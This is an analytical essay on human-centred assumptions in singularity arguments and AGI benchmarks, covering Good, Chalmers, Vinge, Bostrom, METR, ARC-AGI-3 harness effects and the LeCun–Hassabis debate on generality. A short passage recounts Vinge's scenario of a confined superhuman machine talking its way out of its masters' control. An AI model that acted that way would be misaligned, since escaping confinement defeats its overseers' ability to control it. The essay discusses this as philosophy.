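# Human-centred assumptions in judgments of machine intelligence and in talk of the singularity

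## What is being disputed

The singularity is a supposed point at which machines surpass humans and improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control events. Since the 1960s, writers have argued mostly about whether and when it will come, though several technology executives declared in 2026 that it had begun. A separate dispute is about the terms of the claim. Critics say that people who talk of superintelligence measure it against human abilities and model its motives on human ones, while claiming to describe intelligence in general. Defenders reply that the critics rely on their own disputable idea of an objective standard.

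### The claim in steps

The mechanism that most advocates propose is an intelligence explosion: machines that design better machines, in repeated rounds. The argument for it goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. His reasoning is short:

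1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

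The move from step 3 to step 4 needs a link that Good left implicit, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies in *The Singularity*. He reasons that if people built a machine more intelligent than themselves, it would be better than they are at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it could design one more intelligent than itself, and the same goes for its successor.

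Chalmers also names the stages. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after AI+. By "before long" he means within centuries and by "soon after" within decades, which is cautious compared with most predictions in this literature. He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is a disaster, a lack of inclination or a deliberate ban that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. The argument depends most on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.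 He grants that it might fail, for instance if a 10% gain in one generation yielded only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after.

What Chalmers calls plain "AI" is close to what most people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad competence, usually defined by comparison with what humans can do.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology and of an approaching "singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, later tied the word to machines more intelligent than people. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted that people would have the technological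 means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge expected a break with the past by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can run through "what if" cases in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He saw four possible ways of getting there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do, interfaces so close that user and machine count as one superhuman intelligence, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought the break required superhuman intelligence, and without it he foresaw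 only a glut of technical riches.

These writers do not all use "singularity" for the same event. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a moderate sense, which he adopts, in which the singularity is Good's intelligence explosion. In a later reply to his commentators, he again treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as interchangeable. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, separate the machine scenario from one in which people enhance themselves into a posthuman race. For this dispute, it helps to distinguish the explosion from the singularity. An intelligence explosion would be a process among machines and could in principle happen with nobody watching. The singularity in Vinge's sense is a point where "our models must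 be discarded", so it exists only relative to someone whose models fail.

### Where people appear in the definitions

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has worded it in more than one way. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts wisdom and skill in dealing with people among these fields, as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* requires the intellect to perform far better than humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, but it sets humans as the standard of comparison.

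In this literature, to "surpass" always means to surpass people, though not always the same people. Good's machine must outdo any individual, however clever. Chalmers starts from the average human and moves on to the cleverest. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the singularity hypothesis. The abstract of his recent paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes it as the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, while the published text compares them with their human creators. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who take the prospect seriously, speak of systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". These standards are far apart, since a machine could outdo the average person at everything and still fall well short of what several billion people, with their libraries and laboratories, can do together.

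"Human level" has the same dependence, and it can also change. If people acquire brain implants or better drugs, the human level rises, so Chalmers has to stipulate that the baseline stays at current human standards and that people with implanted computing parts count as artificial. Whether a machine has reached the human level also depends in part on whether the human may use a computer. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence.

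The remaining phrase, "domains of interest", leaves open whose interest counts. In an essay for Edge, Bostrom writes "every significant cognitive domain" instead, and "significant" raises the same question. Under either wording, somebody has to choose the tasks. Some such phrase is hard to avoid, because without it a machine would have to beat people at every conceivable task, including tasks nobody has a use for, before it counted as superintelligent.

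Chalmers acknowledges that his argument depends on assuming that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He also points out that a change of scale can undo the result. For example, a quantity that doubles with every generation of machines on one scale (1, 2, 4, 8) rises by equal steps on a logarithmic scale. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with humans' intuitive ones.

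He also tries to do without the notion of intelligence. He needs a capacity *G*, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself. This means that people can create systems with more of *G* than they have, and that a system with more of *G* is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. He then needs another capacity, *H*, such as a specific reasoning ability, that rises when *G* rises enough. If *G* explodes, *H* explodes too. But *H* has to be a capacity "that we care about", since otherwise nobody would have reason to mind whether it exploded. He lists capacities such as doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world and being happy.

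One part of the claim depends less on humans than its wording suggests. The explosion needs a system that can produce a better system, and Chalmers notes that such a system could in principle start far below the human level. Humans serve as the starting point because they are the clearest known case of something that might produce a better system. The roboticist Murray Shanahan (2012) also goes some way in this direction. He borrows the label AI+ for a successor of "significantly greater cognitive sophistication" and remarks that his usage relies less on a notional scale of intelligence.

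### Anthropocentrism, anthropomorphism and putting people first

Three different things go by the name "human-centred", and only two of them are errors about machines.

Anthropocentrism is using humans as the standard for judging other things without good reason. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case in which a neural network has learned a general method of addition that works on new sums but differs from the method people use. Someone who concludes from this difference alone that the network cannot really add is assuming that addition has to be done the human way.

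Under the last clause of the definition, comparing a machine with people is not anthropocentric if there is a good reason to do it. A company that wants software to take over a clerk's work has good reason to test it against clerks. Millière and Rathkopf themselves think that the study of language models (programs trained on large bodies of text to continue a text) presumably has to begin from human abilities. They object to treating those abilities as necessary conditions rather than only as a first guide to what to look for.

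Anthropomorphism is ascribing human traits to something without sufficient evidence. For example, a customer might conclude that a chatbot feels regret because it apologises in response to a complaint. The definition doesn't rule out that the chatbot feels regret, but the apology is weak evidence of it, because a program that has learned from millions of human apologies would produce one either way.

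The view that human interests come first is a moral one, and it need not rest on any judgment of what machines can do or feel. In a power shortage, an official might shut down a data centre full of AI systems to keep a hospital running, and she might do the same even if she were convinced that the systems could suffer. Her decision may be right or wrong, but it involves no mistake about the machines' abilities or feelings, because it does not depend on them. Good once proposed a contrary ethic, which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors"; Vinge reports that most of his friends did not believe in it. Measuring intelligence would not settle this disagreement, which is about how to treat other minds.

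Avoiding one of the two errors does not prevent the other. A researcher may avoid anthropomorphism by refusing on principle to credit a chatbot with feelings or understanding, and then show anthropocentrism by dismissing a sound proof it has produced because no mathematician would have approached it that way. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this combination is common among people who work on machine learning, and that it comes from a reasonable wish to restrain anthropomorphism. Conversely, a forecaster may rate machines on a scale defined without reference to people and still assume that a machine at the top of the scale would be proud or would resent taking orders. The official with the data centre could avoid both errors.

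### Where a human standard can come in

A human standard can enter the singularity claim at five places: the measure of intelligence, the idea of generality, the test, the goals people imagine for the machine, and the account of history. Critics often call the claim as a whole anthropocentric, but an objection that succeeds at one of these places may fail at another.

Chalmers measures how far a superintelligence must go in units of the distance from a mouse to a clever human. Bostrom appeals to generality when he explains why a company or the scientific community is not a superintelligence. Although either can do things no individual can, he says they are not intellects and do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He therefore counts conversation at human speed among the fields that matter.

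The best-known test of machine intelligence, Alan Turing's, uses resemblance to a human as its criterion. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) reports that Turing defined "thinking" for his purposes as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter in a manner resembling a human being.

Assumptions about goals are harder to notice. To show that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk his way out, but the wish to get out comes from the reader, who is imagining being the prisoner. Vinge himself warned that most speculation about superintelligence pictures a human-equivalent mind running fast, which he called weak superhumanity, and that strong superhumanity would be more than this. He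 suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might not reach any human insight in a thousand years. Good expected that man would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine "in his own image", with vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess on what principles later machines would work.

Advocates of what Eden and colleagues call the Argument from Acceleration infer the singularity from a historical trend. They argue that technological progress has long been accelerating and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades. Identifying the trend requires deciding which past events count as progress, and a list drawn up by people may consist mostly of the steps that led to people and their machines.

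One objection to the whole charge of human-centredness is that a critic who calls a standard parochial seems to need a better one to compare it with. People also disagree about what that better standard would be, not least because "objective" has several senses.

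## Human level and superhuman: measuring machines against people

A human-relative measure of machine intelligence takes its unit, its tasks or its pass mark from human performance, so a critic who calls such a measure parochial has to say which of these is at fault. Some of these measures count minutes of human work, others count human moves in a game, and others start from a list of human abilities or jobs. Their designers usually have a practical reason for comparing machines with people, so the comparison alone doesn't make the measures anthropocentric.

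### Minutes of human work

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Length here means the time that skilled people need for the task, whatever time the model takes. The headline figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR computes it like this:

1. It collects tasks, most of them in software, and times people with the relevant skills as they do them.
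2. It runs the model on each task and records how often it succeeds.
3. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be expressed as odds. If people need time *t* for a task and the model's horizon is *h*, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*) raised to some power *b*, where a larger *b* means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, which is the 50% point. An invented model with a horizon of 60 minutes and *b* equal to 1 has odds of 4 to 1 on tasks that take people 15 minutes, so it succeeds 80% of the time. On four-hour tasks its odds are 1 to 4, so it succeeds 20% of the time. Its 50% horizon is therefore 60 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

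A model's measured horizon depends heavily on which people are timed. A programmer who wrote a piece of code may fix a fault in it in half the time an equally skilled newcomer needs. If METR timed only such insiders and every human time halved, the horizon of an unchanged model would halve too. A task that no person can do has no human time, so it cannot be placed on the scale.

### Moves in an unfamiliar game

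ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The paper that introduced the games, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Efficiency could be measured in time, computing power or data, but the designers chose to count only moves, and they admit that the choice is opinionated. A machine loses no points for the time it spends thinking between moves.

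For each level, the scorer divides the number of moves people need by the number the machine needs and squares the result. If people need 10 moves, a machine that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels count as zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a machine that matched people on the first four levels and never finished the fifth would get 10/15, or about 67%. The total score is the average of the scores for all the games.

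A machine can score up to 115% on a single level, but no more than 100% on a game. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* would allow 132% per level, but the paper's text gives 115%. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a system for playing such games, takes a formula from the official scorer that also gives 115%.) Because of the squaring, a machine reaches the 115% ceiling when it uses about 7% fewer moves than people. Beyond this point, a slightly better player and a vastly better one get the same score.

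Ten members of the public try each game, and the designers keep only games that at least two of them finish. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore about people as a group, and it could be true even if most individuals got stuck. The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who failed.

Estimates of how an ordinary person would score differ widely. Alberto's newsletter essay on the results, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, puts humans reliably above 90%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, since its own model scored 38.3%. But the scoring rule makes a low figure plausible, because a player who takes about 1.4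 times as many moves as the baseline loses half the marks for that level.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same games because it was run with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it retains between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to also preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

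| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points with both harnesses at maximum effort and 45 with both at high effort. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games when the harness discarded its reasoning after every move, and 38.3% when the harness kept it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

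Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they suit different comparisons. ARC Prize wants one minimal interface for all companies' models and believes that a future AGI should manage under it. That is a good reason to rank models using the Standard harness. For comparing models with people, the Provider Adapter seems closer to human conditions, at least for memory, because someone playing in the testing centre remembers what she was thinking a move ago without writing it down. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, made a related distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark.

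With the Provider Adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's launch post, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Astra still costs far more than the human testers. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game across the 55 games in that set, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. ARC Prize also declines to call Astra an AGI, arguing that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

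### Mental abilities and paid work

Definitions of AGI are also based on human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require a machine to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from correlations between people's results on many different tests. They take ten broad abilities from the theory, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and weight them equally in the total score.

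The theory is a reasonable source for a list of what educated adults can do. But its categories come from differences among people, so they leave out any ability that everyone has to the same degree or that nobody has. Abilities that go together in people also may not go together in a machine. Weighting the abilities equally is a further decision. A machine with full marks on nine abilities and none on long-term memory would score 90%, even though it would need its job explained again every day.

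OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition counts the tasks people pay for. Caring for an old man counts when a hired nurse does it, but probably not when his daughter does. "Most" might refer to the number of occupations, the hours worked or the wages paid, and these can give different answers. The importance of each task can also change. If machines made translation almost free, it would shrink as a share of paid work, and being good at it would count for less towards "most". Goldfeder and colleagues object that testing the definition would require an ever-growing set of tasks.

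Success at puzzle games doesn't show that a machine meets this definition. EconoTimes (2026) notes that Astra's two scores do not settle the question, and that OpenAI had reported no score for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of tasks from real occupations. A government preparing for unemployment would want evidence from occupational tasks, while a psychologist might care more about the puzzle games.

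### Many dimensions and one comparison

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that no choice of measure can rescue the phrase "smarter than humans". In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of cognition, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, and each comes in degrees.
2. Different minds combine them differently. A squirrel can remember the exact places of several thousand acorns for years, which is beyond any person, and is dim in other ways.
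3. No single measure combines the different kinds. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence.
4. So "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth does not follow. If a system is at least as good as people at every kind of cognition and better at some, it is superior to them. Economists call this relation dominance. Establishing it requires comparing the system with people within each kind of cognition, but not putting every kind on a single scale. For example, a runner who beats her rival at every distance from 100 metres to the marathon is the better runner, however many seconds in the sprint are worth a minute in the marathon.

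Kelly himself relies on such a comparison when he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". Someone could prove him wrong by building such an entity, so the phrase does have a meaning. His objection is then only a prediction, which he supports with two arguments.

One argument against superhuman machines is that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will lose to specialised machines. This is probably true, but a superhuman machine only has to beat people. Trade-offs also limit only what a designer can do with given resources. A modern phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera, but it outdoes a cheap camera, a pocket calculator and a road atlas from 1990 at their own jobs.

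His other argument comes from the history of machines. After two hundred years of industry, machines outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. I think this is his better argument, because it shows that even if machines surpass people at each task, there need not be one machine that surpasses them at every task.

Few customers ever wanted a crane that could also sew, but many people want one program that can translate, write code and do arithmetic, and language models already do all three.

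Dominance is hard to achieve, however, because a single exception rules it out. If two minds differed at random on ten independent abilities, the chance that a given one would be ahead on all ten would be 1 in 1,024. The chance is higher if abilities tend to go together, as they do in people.

Much depends on which tasks are on the list. People do not dominate squirrels if it includes acorn memory, and Astra does not dominate the testers at ARC-AGI-3 if it includes cost per game. Someone who wants to deny that a machine is superhuman can nearly always add another task, while someone who wants to assert it can dismiss the tasks the machine does badly as unimportant. The purpose of the comparison can sometimes settle what belongs on the list. For Good's argument, the ability that matters is designing machines. A system could start an intelligence explosion while being hopeless at conversation,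 so Kelly's point about many dimensions would not count against the argument. Kelly's point is a bigger problem for Bostrom's definition, which leaves open how many exceptions "virtually all" allows.

When a machine is better at some things and a person at others, an overall verdict requires deciding how much each ability counts. Suppose that a machine scores 9 out of 10 for mathematics and 3 for remembering earlier conversations, while a person scores 6 for each. With equal weights they tie. If mathematics counts for 60%, the machine wins by 6.6 to 6, and if it counts for 40%, the person wins by 6 to 5.4. Published rankings of models also depend on weights. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points. The index combines several tests into one number, and other weights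 might produce a different leader.

The alternative is to give no overall verdict. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes describing a model by a profile, which might show that it is more accurate than another model but easier to talk out of a correct answer. A profile is more useful than a rank to someone deciding whether to let a model answer patients' questions. It doesn't establish whether the model is superhuman, and if the profile is uneven, there may be no answer until somebody specifies what the machine is supposed to be better at.

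### From the dunce to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has nearly the opposite complaint. He considers the usual scale of intelligence, with a dunce at the bottom and Einstein at the top, parochial because it magnifies small differences among humans. The dunce and Einstein have brains of the same basic design, and both can hold a conversation and plan for next year, which a mouse cannot. On a scale that included mice and every possible machine, the two men would be at almost the same point. If so, a machine might improve steadily for years while everybody considered it stupid, and then pass from the dunce's level to Einstein's so quickly that people mistook steady progress for a sudden leap.

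OpenAI's best model scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, 7.8% by July and 62.7% in September, in broadly similar set-ups. Part of the jump comes from the scoring, which squares the ratio of human moves to machine moves. A machine that goes from using ten times as many moves as a human to twice as many rises from 1% to 25%, so early progress is hard to see. Progress was slower in chess, where programs played at the level of weak club players in the 1960s and took about thirty years to beat a world champion.

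Yudkowsky's complaint also requires a scale of intelligence on which gaps have sizes, and Kelly denies that there is one. An order is enough to put a mouse below a dunce and a dunce below Einstein, but not to call the second gap small compared with the first. Chalmers needs such a scale too when he measures superintelligence by the distance from a mouse to a clever human. The shared design of human brains is some evidence that people differ little, but it doesn't provide a unit for measuring the difference. Kelly and Yudkowsky both reject the familiar ladder of intelligence, but Kelly thinks there is no ladder at all, while Yudkowsky thinks people misjudge the distances between its rungs.

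### How good is a chess champion?

Chess has fixed rules and exact records, so people can agree on the facts about a player's ability and still judge it very differently depending on what they compare it with. Magnus Carlsen was world champion from 2013 to 2023. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, use his skill as an example of an ability that looks great only by human standards.

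Carlsen is extraordinarily good at chess compared with other people. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the points in their games. Carlsen's rating peaked in 2014 at 2882, the highest any person had reached. A decent club player rated 1800 could expect about two points from a thousand games against him.

Carlsen is weak against the best chess programs. Rating lists put the strongest at about 3600, so he would be expected to score one or two points in a hundred games. That estimate is rough, because the programs' ratings come mostly from games against one another, but few experts would expect him to win a match. The club player is further below Carlsen on this scale than Carlsen is below the program, so the differences among humans are not small.

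Perfect play is a standard that does not depend on an opponent. Working backwards from checkmate, computers have solved every chess position with at most seven pieces on the board, kings included, so anyone can look up the result with best play and check whether a move throws away a win or a draw. A champion plays the simple endings perfectly and will always win with king and rook against a lone king. Even very strong players fail at harder endings. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with king and queen against king and rook, with a computer defending perfectly. He failed to win within the fifty moves allowed, and on a second attempt he won only on the fiftieth. Some forced wins with seven pieces take more than 500 moves, and no person could be expected to find them. Nobody has solved the whole game, so nobody knows how far Carlsen, or the best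 program, is from perfection in an ordinary opening.

If people are ranked by the computing resources needed to beat them, the chess champion ranks lowest of all. In 1997 IBM needed Deep Blue, a purpose-built machine that examined about 200 million positions a second, to defeat Garry Kasparov. Today a phone is enough, and it uses less power than the 20 watts that ARC Prize assumes for a human brain. However, this measure partly reflects the skill of programmers and chip designers. In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. The same moves would have been just as good in a later decade, but a machine that could beat them would have cost far less.

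All four verdicts are true at once. Two people who argue about whether Carlsen is "really" good at chess may agree about every game he has played and every position in the tables, and differ only about what to compare him with. Calling a program superhuman at chess is likewise a comparison with people, and anyone can check it against the results. It would be anthropocentric to infer that the program must be close to the best possible play because it ranks above the champion, since the comparison with humans doesn't measure how far the best human is from perfect play.

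## Whether human intelligence is general

Goldfeder and colleagues use the chess champion's weakness against machines to support a much larger claim, that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way". If true, this would undermine most definitions of AGI, which take the human mind as their example of a general one. LeCun, a co-author, has held the view for some time. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". He was blunter on a podcast in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly contradicted him. The paper by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv appeared in February 2026 and includes a reply to Hassabis.

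### The case that humans are specialists

The paper's argument runs roughly like this:

1. People call a mind general if it can do, or learn to do, what people can. They then name the human mind as the model of generality, which is circular.
2. Evolution fitted humans to the tasks that mattered for their survival. They adapt very well within that range and badly outside it.
3. People overlook this because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.
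4. So human intelligence is specialised and only seems general to its owners.
5. A definition of AGI that covers every computable task describes something nobody can build, while one that covers only human tasks does not describe anything general.
6. So AGI is an incoherent target, and researchers should replace it.

The charge of circularity is weaker than it seems. If "general" means "having the range of a human mind", then humans are general by definition, which is uninformative but true. To deny it, Goldfeder and colleagues have to define the word differently, and they mostly use it to mean "able to handle any task". Few people use it that way. A general practitioner, for example, treats a wide range of complaints and refers the rest. Sullivan, in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, reports that many researchers make this reply to LeCun. People can lose at some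 tasks and fail to imagine others and still be generalists, especially compared with a narrow tool such as a calculator.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing over a word. They reply that the word matters when a whole field takes it as its goal, because the belief in human generality has led people to define AGI as the imitation of humans, which is too narrow an aim. That is a reason to choose a wider aim, but it is still coherent to aim for a machine that could do any mental work an educated adult can do.

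Their evidence about evolution includes Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for computers, and vice versa. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports LeCun's version, that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still can't do what any cat can. The paradox does show that how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. Walking feels easy because natural selection has refined movement for hundreds of millions of years.

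The paradox is weaker evidence about what people can learn. Natural selection never favoured anyone for solving differential equations, yet students learn to solve them. Either the range of tasks that evolution prepared people for is enormous, or people can adapt to tasks outside it. Goldfeder and colleagues say only that people cannot adapt to many such tasks "at a high level". But they judge a high level in chess by the best machines, and someone who loses to a machine has still learned the game. Their other example is echolocation, which bats do far better than people, but some blind people can tell where a wall is by clicking their tongues and listening to the echo.

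LeCun said on the podcast that nobody notices the limits because "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", and that there are many problems people cannot imagine. Goldfeder and colleagues add that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, which are rules that give an answer for every possible input. For example, there are about a million possible sets of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and the number of rules that assign a yes or a no to each set has more than 315,000 digits. Most of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to memorise a table with a million entries, which a phone could do but a person could not. With 300 questions, the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no machine could hold it. Every finite system can therefore represent only an infinitesimal fraction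 of the possible functions, so the small fraction that people can represent does not show that humans are more specialised than other possible minds.

### Computing anything and learning anything

Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder, he grants that any practical, finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from. He uses "general" to mean that such a system's architecture is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He considers human brains and today's large AI models to be "approximate Turing Machines". He also finds it amazing that people could invent chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

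A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Turing showed that a single such machine can imitate any other if the other machine's rules are written on its tape. A system is Turing-complete if, with unlimited memory and time, it could carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

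A person with a pencil and unlimited paper meets this condition, because she can follow a table of rules. (A brain on its own has finite memory, which is presumably why Hassabis says "approximate".) She could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and play chess exactly as it did, even if she didn't understand the game. At a minute per position, she would need about 380 years to do what Deep Blue did in a second.

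Turing-completeness is also common. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, is Turing-complete, and nobody thinks the grid is intelligent. Turing-completeness therefore cannot be what makes brains "extremely general", as Hassabis calls them. It does mean that a person with enough paper and patience could carry out any computable procedure.

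Learning a procedure from examples is harder than carrying one out. If Hassabis's sentence is about a single learner, a proof by Shane Legg, his DeepMind co-founder, shows that it is false. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, with unlimited time, memory and data. For any such program, one can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong by repeatedly running it on the digits so far and adding the opposite of what it predicts. For example, one program predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, and 1 if there is a tie. It starts by predicting 1, so the first digit is 0. It then predicts 0, so the second digit is 1. The digits are now tied, so it predicts 1 again, and the third digit is 0. The result is 010101 and so on, a pattern that a child would spot but that this program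 gets wrong at every step.

A better program would learn this pattern but fail on another sequence in the same way. Legg shows that random guessing doesn't avoid the problem either. If the brain is a kind of computer, as Hassabis believes, the proof applies to brains too. Hassabis may mean only that a brain could run whatever learning program suits the task, but somebody or something would still have to find that program.

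Legg defines the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest program that produces it. He also proves that, for any level of complexity, there is a predictor that learns every computable sequence up to that level, but the predictor must itself be about that complex. This gives some support to talk of general intelligence, because one learner can be more general than another in a sense that does not depend on humans, though greater generality of this kind requires a more complex learner.

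Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing-complete, and that it wouldn't matter if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good reply to anyone who infers practical ability from what a brain could do with unlimited memory. But machines also have finite memory and time, so the reply cannot show that the human mind is narrow compared with any machine that people might build.

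### No free lunch

The No Free Lunch theorem is a result about averages over all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue that no machine can be good at everything. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for classification, the task of putting the right label on each item. A learner sees the correct labels of some items and predicts the rest. If there are *k* possible labels and every way of labelling the items is equally likely, every learner can expect to get (*k* − 1)/*k* of the unseen items wrong. With two labels that is half, which is no better than random guessing.

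Suppose someone has eaten a hundred brown mushrooms without harm and finds two more. Each may be edible or poisonous, so there are four possibilities. The table shows the percentage of the two mushrooms she would classify correctly with each of two possible guesses.

| The truth | She guesses that both are edible | She guesses that only the first is edible |
|---|---|---|
| Both edible | 100% | 50% |
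| Only the first edible | 50% | 100% |
| Only the second edible | 50% | 0% |
| Both poisonous | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The other two guesses are the opposites of these and also average 50%. Her hundred safe meals make no difference, because all four possibilities fit them equally well and count equally. Any method of learning from the meals produces one of the four guesses, or a random choice among them, so every method averages 50%.

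The result depends on treating all the possibilities as equally likely. If she thinks "both edible" is 70% likely and each of the others 10%, then guessing that both are edible scores 80% on average, and guessing that both are poisonous scores 20%. Lattimore and Hutter point out that unequal chances don't always make one guess better than another. If she knew only that the mushrooms were either both edible or both poisonous, with equal chances, every guess would still average 50%.

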